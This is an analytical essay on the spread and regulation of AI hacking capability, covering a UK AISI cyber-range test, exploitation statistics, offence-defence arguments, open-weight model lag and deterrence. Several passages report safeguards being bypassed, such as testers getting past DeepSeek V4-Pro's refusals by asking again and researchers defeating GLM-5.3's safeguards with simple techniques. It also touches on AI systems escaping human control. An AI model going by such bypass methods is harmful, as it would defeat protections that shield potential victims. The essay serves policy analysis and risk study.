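In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company's research systems in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous generation, failed every time. No human helped the models. They formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its test ranges before. AISI's chief executive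 said the institute had expected the range to resist AI models for much longer.

The conditions of the test matter as much as the score. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so the results do not describe what a member of the public would get from them.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders or responding to them.
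- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
- AISI had turned off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the old equipment that clutters most companies.

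Most of these made the models' task easier. The lack of a security team may matter most, because a competent team would have 15 hours to notice an intruder who spent that long running experiments on its network. The last item on the list both helped and hindered the models, since many real intruders get in through forgotten old machines and careless users. AISI also pointed out that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. It did not measure uplift in the strict sense, which is how much the models would help a human attacker. But if a model can do the whole job alone, it gives a person with no skill nearly all the ability he needs for an attack, provided that he can get the model without its safeguards.

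Other tests gave similar results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement for one generation, although GPT-6 Astra still failed more than 60 per cent of the challenges. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest category, and AISI said that its own results supported the rating. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

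### What attackers have done so far

If AI had already made attacks much easier, one might expect to see the damage. Software flaws are convenient to count because researchers record them in a public catalogue, under numbers known as CVEs, and security companies track which ones attackers use.

The number of recorded flaws has risen steeply. Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, counted 48,196 in 2025, or 132 a day. By 9 November 2026 the year's total was 93,450, or about 299 a day. AI tools account for much of the growth, but APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also attributes it to changes in how people report flaws.

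Attackers have not kept pace with the discovery of flaws. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, by VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws and their exploitation, identified 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have exploited in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4 per cent of the number published, down from 1.9 per cent a year earlier. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 per cent, so these flaws were no more likely to be exploited than others. The Next Web reports that VulnCheck's researcher concluded the importance of AI-assisted discovery had been exaggerated relative to the evidence.

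He is right about discovery, but a low percentage is a poor measure of harm. If the share of recorded flaws that attackers use stays at 1.4 per cent while the number recorded doubles, the number they use doubles too. The share actually fell, but the number of newly exploited flaws still grew by 10 per cent over the previous six months, while published flaws grew by 45 per cent. Attackers were also quicker. For exploited flaws, the median time between publication and known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, by VulnCheck's figures. But the share of exploited flaws already in use by the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 per cent. A count of flaws does not measure how many victims each one had, and it leaves out intruders who log in with a stolen password.

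These figures end in June, before either Astra model existed. Later reports come mostly from the NCSC, and their account changed within a few weeks. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency's head, Richard Horne, warned on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI.

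Attacks that use AI can become more common without the total number of attacks rising, because criminals who used to work by hand may have switched tools, as office workers have. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks were new, and that the tools gave attackers no ability a typical one would have lacked. Attackers gained speed, scale, persistence and lower costs by combining freely available hacking software, much of it written for defenders to test their own networks, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

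So far, AI has made ordinary cyberattacks cheaper and faster. In a test, models also did what used to take a skilled team, but the target was a simulated company that nobody was defending. There is no public record of anyone using a model as capable as Astra to cause a catastrophe. This evidence partly supports premise 1, which concerns destructive power that once required a state or a team of experts.

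### Whether defenders outnumber attackers

A model that can find a flaw for a criminal can also find it for someone who wants to repair it, and many more people want to repair things than to break them.

Howard argues for open models on the grounds that, although some people will use powerful AI to hurt others, most will use it to create and to protect. He compares a world in which the best academics in computer security and biological weapons all work with the full power of AI and publish what they learn with one in which only a handful of employees at a company have such access. He expects that he would be safer in the first. He also argues that an AI system able to use a weak facility to cause harm must be able to identify that facility, so defenders with the same system can find it and strengthen it in advance. If a benchtop DNA printer turned out to be able to make a dangerous pathogen,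 he says, securing every such printer would be a big job, but a smaller and less intrusive one than restricting every computer.

Network defenders now make a version of this argument from experience. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who works for Cisco Talos, complains that the growing restrictions on leading models hamper security teams during an incident, while attackers face none.

Defenders surely outnumber attackers, but how much this helps depends on the kind of defence. It helps when one person's work protects everyone, as when a programmer fixes a widely used piece of code and millions of computers install the correction. It helps much less when each target needs its own protection, or when the defence takes longer than the attack.

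Bengio questions the claim that if everyone had a human-level AI system, the good ones would defeat the bad ones by outnumbering them. He says the outcome depends on the balance between offence and defence, and a rational attacker will choose a kind of attack that lets a minority win. For example, an attacker could develop a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, so that people would be dying while the defenders were still looking for a cure.

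Bengio has in mind AI systems that have escaped human control, which would not share a human attacker's fear of being infected by the pathogen. But human attackers can also choose how to attack. If defenders make 99 kinds of attack hopeless, a determined attacker will turn to the hundredth. Howard's many defenders would have to be good enough in every area, including those where few of them work.

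In computer security, those places are fairly clear. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, names free and open-source software projects, small businesses, and the old control systems that run municipal water and electricity. These organisations are the least likely to have staff who could use an AI model for defence if given one. CSIS recommends giving them money and expertise, as well as publishing some of the tools.

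Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A criminal running an AI agent on someone else's network has little reason to care if it breaks something, whereas a hospital has to worry about the damage an agent could do with permission to change settings and shut down machines on the hospital's network. Equal access to a model therefore need not benefit both sides equally, though the defenders' disadvantage could shrink as agents become more reliable.

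### The offence-defence rule

Howard and Bengio can both be right, about different technologies. Hendrycks and colleagues turn this into a rule for deciding what to restrict. If a technology is defence-dominant, meaning it helps defenders more than attackers, it should spread widely. If it is offence-dominant and the harm it can do is catastrophic, meaning the harm scales up instead of staying local, its spread should be limited. If it favours attackers but the harm is local, they call the matter debatable. Under this rule, Howard's conclusion holds wherever his assumption about defence is correct.

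They then argue that AI often favours attack over defence in the two fields that matter most to them. In biology, they reason that developing a treatment for an engineered pathogen is slow and complicated, and that many natural viruses still have no cure. Meanwhile the pathogen copies itself, so each week of delay does more harm than the last.

It is hard to dispute that biology favours the attacker once someone has released a dangerous and contagious pathogen. AI may shorten the design of a vaccine to days, but people still have to test, manufacture and administer it. The argument is weaker for the stages before release. An attacker must first make the pathogen, and the laboratory trial and the history of failed programmes suggest that most attempts would fail at this point. Howard's DNA printers belong to the same stage, where a fairly small number of suppliers could refuse or report a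 suspicious customer. So a biological attack can be very hard to carry out, even though biology is offence-dominant in the sense that a successful attack is very hard to stop. The rule stated by Hendrycks and colleagues does not separate these two difficulties. It may not need to for their purpose, because the harm is so large that even a low success rate would put such a capability in their restricted category. But the case for restriction in biology therefore rests more on the size of the possible harm than on any measured advantage that AI has given to attackers.

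Hendrycks and colleagues concede that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, can be resilient. They are concerned about critical infrastructure, which suffers from what they call patch lag. In a power station or a waterworks, a patch that corrects a flawed program may go uninstalled for years or decades because the equipment cannot stop running, the company that wrote the software has gone out of business, or the new version would not work with some other old machine. Defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that they overlooked.

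In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so that they can find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of what it finds. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that on one academic test, models found fewer than 20 per cent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and more than 85 per cent in 2026.

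Repair has been much slower than discovery. On 2 November, Anthropic's ledger contained 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the preceding two months.

| Anthropic's public ledger | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
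|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

The ledger marks 217 findings as fixed, but most of the other almost 38,000 had not reached the volunteers and companies who maintain the software, so they should not be read as failures. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 4,866 had reached them without being marked as fixed, so the fixed share of reported flaws was about 4 per cent. The ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis that accepts part of VulnCheck's criticism and rejects part, points out. And some findings did not need a repair. The maintainers of curl, which very many other programs use to transfer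 data, looked at 34 published reports and rejected 19 as not being security flaws. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

Even after these corrections, the slow steps are those done by people. Anthropic said in October that its staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. After that review, a maintainer has to understand the report and write a fix, and everyone who uses the program has to install it. AI has made flaws much easier to find but has so far helped less with the other steps. Attackers can skip most of the later steps because they need only one flaw that works and nobody has to approve their code.

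Well-staffed projects are coping better. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn, and the largest software companies were fixing hundreds in one update. For them, AI may already favour the defence. The same model can therefore favour the defenders of a browser but the attackers of a waterworks, where a successful attack would do more harm.

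This makes the rule hard to apply, because it classifies technologies, while here the advantage of attack or defence depends on the target. Someone who releases a model's weights can't limit their use to browsers. The advantage may also change over time. A program has a limited number of flaws, and each is gone once everyone has installed a correction. If AI helps defenders find most of them, and programmers don't add new ones just as quickly, the long-run balance could favour defence even though the first year or two favours attack. That is a reason to let defenders go first, which is roughly what Glasswing tries to do, but not a reason for permanent restriction. Letting defenders go first also does little for equipment that nobody will ever patch.

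Hendrycks and colleagues support their view with the history of missile defence. The United States spent heavily in the 1980s on a shield against nuclear missiles and never got one that worked. This is a good reason not to assume that defence always catches up. But a missile shield had to stop nearly every warhead, while a company still benefits from blocking most intrusions. The analogy fits an attack on a national power grid much better than it fits everyday crime.

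### Marginal risk

Critics of restriction often reply that finding that a model can help a criminal does not show that it has made anyone less safe, because information about pathogens is already in libraries and hacking tools are already on the internet. The standard form of this objection comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which asks for evidence of marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds beyond that of closed models or older technology such as search engines.

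Their framework has six steps. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and how, then assesses the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, and considers how easily society could defend itself against the increase. The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. When they applied the framework to past studies of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found that the research was insufficient to establish how much open models add to the risk.

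This was a fair verdict for biology at that time. Two studies from early 2024 did include a comparison group, and neither found a clear effect. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, at the research organisation RAND, had teams plan a biological attack with or without a language model, and the plans were about equally viable. OpenAI gave 100 people, half of them with doctorates in biology, questions about creating a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant.

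Newer trials by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues partly answer the critics. Both made the comparison that critics had asked for, between people who had AI models and people who had only the internet. Their results differed because one tested work at a computer and the other tested laboratory work. Neither trial compared open models with closed ones or examined the defences that an attacker would still face after a successful experiment.

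The Zero Energy test does less well by this standard. AISI reported no group of human hackers attempting the same network, with or without AI, so there is no full baseline for comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure provides a partial one, since it shows that people with only the previous generation of model and no skills of their own could not have done it. A professional team might well have succeeded, but probably not for $168. Asking about marginal risk can mislead if it means asking only whether AI makes possible an attack that nobody could carry out before. For most cyberattacks it does not, and the NCSC says the same of the attacks it has seen. But AI may have greatly increased the number of people who can afford an attack that used to need a professional team, and premise 1 is about that number. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly judges that AI is unlikely to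 change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

Kapoor and colleagues were right that a regulator who ignores the baseline will restrict things that make no difference, but the choice of baseline causes another difficulty. Once a capable open model is on the internet, the developer of a similar one can truthfully say that it adds very little risk, and so can the developer of a slightly better model a few months later. After ten such releases, the total increase in risk could be large although no single step was, so a regulator who always uses the latest baseline may never find a release worth restricting. Measuring each release against the world before any of them would avoid this, but would also blame the tenth developer for what the first nine had done.

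## How capabilities spread and how long restriction can delay them

The baseline for marginal risk changes as other developers catch up. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public. By late September anyone could download GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai with comparable hacking ability, so the capability had been restricted to a few for about five months. People who favour restriction think such delays are worthwhile and that rules could lengthen them. Critics think the delays are too short to rely on and that the drawbacks of extending them would be too great.

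### Routes from a few holders to many

The fastest route is publication. A developer posts the weights, and anyone with enough computing power can have the whole capability the same day.

A thief gets just as much, but the model may not spread any further. An intelligence service that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, but other people who get hold of one may not. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody shared them on the forum 4chan.

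A rival can imitate a closed model without access to its weights by asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers, which researchers call distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of the Chinese company DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. The seller can close suspicious accounts, but it has to show customers the answers they pay for. Distillation passes on only what the answers contain, though, so a rival's model learns little about hacking from a closed model that refuses to discuss it.

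Cheaper training is usually the slowest route and the hardest to block. Even if nobody publishes, steals or imitates a model, better chips and methods let other developers build an equivalent one for less. Keeping methods secret slows these developers down, but they can discover the same methods themselves. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised an encryption method that the agency kept secret. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the same method in 1977 and made it public.

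A rule that blocks one route may leave the others open. Better security at AI companies stops theft but not publication, and a ban on publication doesn't stop a rival from training its own model two years later.

### Why the largest developers meet new dangers first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple theoretical model to show that falling training costs help the leaders as well as the followers. In the model, an AI system's performance depends on how much its developer spends on computing. The number of computing operations a dollar buys depends on the hardware, and the performance those operations produce depends on the algorithms. As hardware and algorithms improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it, which the paper calls the access effect. A given budget also achieves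 more, so developers who were already ahead advance further, which it calls the performance effect.

A hypothetical example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a large laboratory spends $100 million on training, a mid-sized company $10 million and a university group $1 million, and a dangerous "Capability X" costs $200 million today, so nobody has it. The laboratory gets it when efficiency doubles, the company when efficiency has risen twentyfold, and the university group when it has risen two-hundredfold. By then, the laboratory's $100 million buys training that would have cost $20 billion at the start, and the laboratory may have discovered a Capability Y that nobody else can reach.

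Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can address the most severe risks for a time by overseeing a few large developers, who will probably encounter dangerous capabilities first. Those developers will also have better models for defence when weaker ones reach criminals. But a better model does not always help the defender. For example, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) write in a later version of the paper that even a very capable protein-predicting model can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

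The theoretical model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that nobody uses a model they did not train. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept some of their methods private, which widens their lead. Published weights narrow that lead because people can download a model without paying to train it.

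The claim that large developers reach dangerous capabilities first also has exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A regulator who watched only the largest training runs would miss a specialised biological model of that size. Pilz and colleagues also warn that developers may not discover some of a model's capabilities until the public, including malicious users, has access to it. If one of those capabilities is dangerous, the delay before others gain it would end before anyone had made use of that time.

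### How fast the cost falls

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the cost of using AI to reach a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on an exam in PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

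Suppose a developer spends $100 million to train a model with a dangerous capability, and the cost of reproducing that capability also falls 13-fold a year. Reproducing it would cost about $7.7 million after one year and $600,000 after two. Roodman and Bye measured the cost of using models, so this example assumes that training costs fall equally fast.

Training costs may well fall more slowly than prices. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of ability until competitors match it. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from lower profits, which don't make models cheaper to train. The fall in price also slows with time, from about 75-fold a year when a score is first reached to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

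Older figures on training also suggest a lower rate. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that the computation needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these imply that the cost of reaching that level fell about 3.6-fold a year. The price of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell at a similar rate, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year. The table applies both rates to the same $100 million capability.

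| Years after the first training run | Cost if it falls 13-fold a year | Cost if it falls 3.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $7.7 million | $28 million |
| 2 | $0.6 million | $7.7 million |
| 3 | $46,000 | $2.1 million |

The difference matters a great deal to a lone attacker, who might find $46,000 but not $2.1 million. It matters much less to a rich organisation such as Aum Shinrikyo, which had assets of at least $300 million and could have paid the original price. A higher starting price would not add a long delay. If the first training run cost $1 billion, the price would fall to each later level about 11 months later at the faster rate and about 22 months later at the slower one. Besides money, large training runs require scarce chips and skilled engineers.

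Separately, the cost of using a model matters to people who already have access to one. AISI paid $168 for a typical successful attack on its Zero Energy network. If that cost fell 13-fold, the same attack would cost about $13. The saving would make little difference to an attacker with one target, but it would matter a great deal to a criminal who wants to try ten thousand companies.

### How far behind open models are

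As long as some companies publish their models' weights, nobody has to wait for training to become cheap to get these capabilities. How long restriction can delay their spread then depends mostly on how far the best open models trail the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the best open model on a broad index of abilities. The lag was 64 days on 4 November, when the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 93 days on 3 December, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so an estimate depends partly on the day it is made.

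Estimates of the lag are longer for cyber capabilities. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading closed models had reached 171. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

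In the summer, before GLM-5.3 came out, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The table lists these results alongside two general estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Date of estimate | Ability compared | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
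| May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | General | 3 months |

The estimates in this table use different tests, so they can't be used to identify a trend. A short lag in general capabilities also doesn't imply an equally short lag in hacking, and Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability (see "What restrictions cost law-abiding users").

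The true lag may be somewhat longer than the general figures suggest. Raschka compares open models only with closed ones that the public can use, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Open models also seem to do worse on long tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was about four months behind on short exercises but nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks with many steps, though it regards the simulations as weaker evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models* notes that the evaluator METR rated a November 2025 Kimi model as equal to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then about nine months old. However, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

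All these estimates are under a year, and within about another year the capability may run on an ordinary computer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. To restrict a capability at that point, a government would have to control what people run on their computers at home, which is what Howard fears.

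Raschka's figures also show that one country acting alone could currently do little to delay the spread of capabilities. If American companies had never published any weights, the best open model would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a lag of 93 days. If Chinese companies alone had published none, the lag would have been up to 84 days longer, because the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A substantial delay would need both countries, or at least the companies in both, to withhold weights.

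### Why nobody can undo a release

Once an open model is released, AISI points out, its developer permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, improve filters or withdraw the model. People can share copies of the weights and run them on private machines where nobody is watching. They can also retrain the model to remove its safety training, though AISI's testers had little need to do this with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. When it occasionally refused one of their hacking exercises, they got past the refusal by asking again.

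A law against possessing a model's weights would not recover copies that have already spread. It might lead companies to delete their copies and websites to stop offering them, which would keep the model from some casual users, but the people the law is meant to stop are the most likely to ignore it.

A developer who withholds a harmless model can correct the mistake by publishing it a month later, with only a month of use lost, but a developer who publishes a dangerous model can't undo the release. This is a good reason to wait and test a model when nobody yet knows what it can do. It is a weaker reason to wait indefinitely, because more use is lost the longer the model is withheld, and it is much weaker once an equally capable model is already in circulation.

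A model's release is permanent, but in computer security it can become less dangerous with age. The model's knowledge of software flaws becomes less useful as developers fix them, provided that users install the fixes. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had issued a fix for the most important flaw a month earlier, but attackers still used one of the tools that June in NotPetya, an attack that did about $10 billion of damage around the world. In biology an old model may stay dangerous for longer, because the human body can't be patched like software.

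### Adaptation buffers and early limits

In 2025 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued against trying to stop the spread of dangerous AI capabilities. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* starts from the view she opposes, which resembles premises 1 and 2 of the reply. She proposes that society instead use "adaptation buffers" to make itself harder to hurt, which she calls more realistic and less authoritarian. An adaptation buffer is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it, according to *Helen Toner*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with her.

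The figures on cost and lag support her on realism. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, likewise argue that controlling the spread becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. By adaptation they mean reducing the harm to expect from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. (Defensive technology as an alternative to restriction comes up in "Whether limiting spread requires concentrated control".)

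Nuclear weapons have spread to only a few states in eighty years. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* attributes this partly to the need for enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that inspectors can look for. Even so, enforcement took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Training a leading AI model requires a great many advanced chips, which are also physical and hard to make, but running a copy takes far fewer.

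Some supporters of nonproliferation accept all this but argue that early limits matter most because enforcement gets harder every year. In the invented example, a government trying to control Capability X would at first have to deal with one laboratory, then with every mid-sized company, and eventually with every university group. A rule that began as a few inspections would end as surveillance of a large part of the population. If a government waits to see whether adaptation works and it doesn't, cheap, limited controls may no longer be available. Pilz and colleagues take a similar view of the worst cases. They want governments to watch for heavily offence-dominant capabilities and prepare ways to restrict them.

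This is a strong argument for being ready to act early, but its supporters tend to overlook a drawback. Early on, people know least about what a model can do, so a government that restricts every capability that might be catastrophic will restrict many that are not. Early action also doesn't prevent university groups from later learning to train Capability X themselves. The government must then either extend its control to them or give up, so an early limit on the laboratory only delays the spread unless somebody is willing to keep expanding it.

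Early limits and adaptation buffers are therefore less opposed than they sound. Limits on a few large developers can lengthen the buffer, giving society more time to prepare defences. The two approaches still conflict over capabilities for which no adequate defence will be ready when the buffer ends. Toner's approach helps least with these capabilities, but the alternative is a restriction with no natural end.

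### What a few months can buy

The months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 are the closest thing to a test of restriction. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders with access to Mythos Preview used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The researchers work for Anthropic, which chose the restriction policy and competes with Z.ai. Finding flaws is also easier than fixing them, as the slow pace of repairs in Anthropic's public ledger showed. Still, defenders did a considerable amount of work before attackers could download a similar model.

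Z.ai had also tried delaying wider access. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights were public within weeks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests.

The disaster some people had predicted did not follow immediately. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, argued in early autumn that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. A run of serious software flaws and reported break-ins then followed, which people named "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view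 but is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent adjustment.

His evidence does not quite support his claim about April. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent five months using a comparable model to look for flaws. A quiet September could mean that the capability was never very dangerous or that the head start worked, and nobody can rerun the year without the head start to find out which.

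Defenders who use a head start to write thousands of fixes gain little unless they also get those fixes onto people's computers quickly, because attackers can use each published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks before the fixes had reached users, for about $1,000 of computing.

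How defenders use a delay matters more than how long it lasts. Suppose again that a million people each have a 1 in 10 million chance of attacking in a given year, and that every attack succeeds. Over ten years, they would carry out an average of one successful attack. If a restriction keeps the capability from them for the first six months and nothing else changes, the average falls to 0.95. If defenders use those six months to make half of all later attacks fail, it falls to about 0.48. The figures are illustrative, but delay alone prevents only the harm that would have happened during the delay, while a lasting improvement in defence keeps preventing harm afterwards.

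In six months, a browser maker or a large software company can find and repair many flaws, a government can test a model and warn the operators of vulnerable systems, and DNA suppliers could tighten their checks on customers. Replacing the control systems of a country's waterworks or negotiating anything like the nuclear treaty takes longer, and nobody can finish a vaccine against a pathogen that does not exist yet. In those cases, a six-month delay is worth little more than the 0.05 of an attack in the calculation, and a government that wanted more would have to keep renewing the restriction against a growing number of people.

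## Which actors can be deterred

A six-month delay matters less if the people who gain the capability afterwards are afraid to use it. For decades, several governments have been able to destroy one another's cities and have not done so, and the usual explanation is fear of retaliation. According to premise 3 of the reply, that fear will not stop some of the people who would gain dangerous AI capabilities. Few would deny that such people exist, but there is disagreement over how many there are and whether they include terrorist organisations and rogue states.

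### What a threat needs

Deterrence by punishment prevents an attack by threatening retaliation that the attacker would not accept. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) set out its conditions in *Deterring Terrorism*. The attacker must understand the threat and give some weight to consequences when he makes decisions. The defender must be able to find him, or at least to damage something he values more than what he expects to gain. The attacker must also believe that punishment will follow if he attacks but not if he refrains.

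People tend to forget the last condition, that the punishment must depend on what the actor does next. Before Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway, its leaders had learned that the police were about to raid its premises. The threat of punishment was credible, but the cult faced it whether or not it attacked, so the threat gave it no reason to hold back.

Trager and Zagorcheva describe a plot as a series of steps, and expect a plotter to give up at any step where the risk of punishment outweighs the prospect of success. In symbols, he gives up when

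q × C > s × B

Here q is the chance that someone catches him, C is how much he would mind the punishment, s is the chance that the attack succeeds, and B is how much he wants it to succeed. Suppose a plot has a 5 per cent chance of success and the police have a 20 per cent chance of catching the plotter. He gives up if C is more than a quarter of B. Now suppose an AI system doubles his chance of success and, because he no longer needs accomplices, halves the chance that the police catch him. He then gives up only if C is greater than B. The numbers are invented to illustrate how AI could weaken deterrence even if nobody becomes more violent and sentences stay the same.

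Deterrence by denial works by making an attack unlikely to succeed, which lowers s. The defender does not need to know who the attacker is, and denial can influence people who are willing to die, as long as they care about succeeding. Trager and Zagorcheva think it can help against every type of terrorist group. Sceptics point out that attackers move to softer targets, as al-Qaeda did in 1998 when it bombed American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, which were less protected than those in the Middle East. Trager and Zagorcheva reply that the attackers had to settle for targets they valued less. This is more reassuring for embassies than for computer networks, where an old waterworks can be both the softest target and one of the most damaging to hit.

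### Five kinds of attacker

The table applies the conditions for punishment to the actors who come up most often in the debate. The entries are rough, and individual cases will differ.

| Attacker | Can the defender find it? | What does it have to lose? | Is the threat credible? | Does it weigh costs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major power | Usually | Cities, armed forces, the government itself | Yes for a catastrophic attack, doubtful for a minor one | Usually |
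| Rogue state | Usually | The rulers' hold on power | Yes for a catastrophic attack, less so if it has nuclear weapons | Usually |
| Terrorist organisation | Often, with enough effort | Its cause, its supporters, sometimes territory | Yes, but not against many groups at once | As a group, usually |
| Criminal gang | Sometimes | Money and liberty | Weak while a foreign government shelters it | Yes |
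| Lone attacker | Often only after the attack | Sometimes nothing he cares about | Yes | Varies greatly |

Threats between major powers work best against the most destructive acts. A government has little doubt that a nuclear-armed rival would retaliate for an attack on the rival's capital, but it may well doubt that the rival would start a war over a hacked ministry, since the war would harm the rival far more than the hack did. This is reassuring if the concern is catastrophe, but it also explains why states keep hacking each other.

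Criminal gangs also have reason to avoid causing mass death, which would earn them nothing and bring intelligence agencies after them. In May 2021 a ransomware attack by a gang called DarkSide led to the shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline. The gang announced that it only wanted money, and about a week after the attack it said it was closing down under American pressure. The gang's response suggests that it did not want to be responsible for cutting off a country's fuel, though the pressure probably did not end its members' crimes, since they may have carried on under another name. The greater danger from gangs may be that they cause a catastrophe by accident, or sell their access to somebody who wants one.

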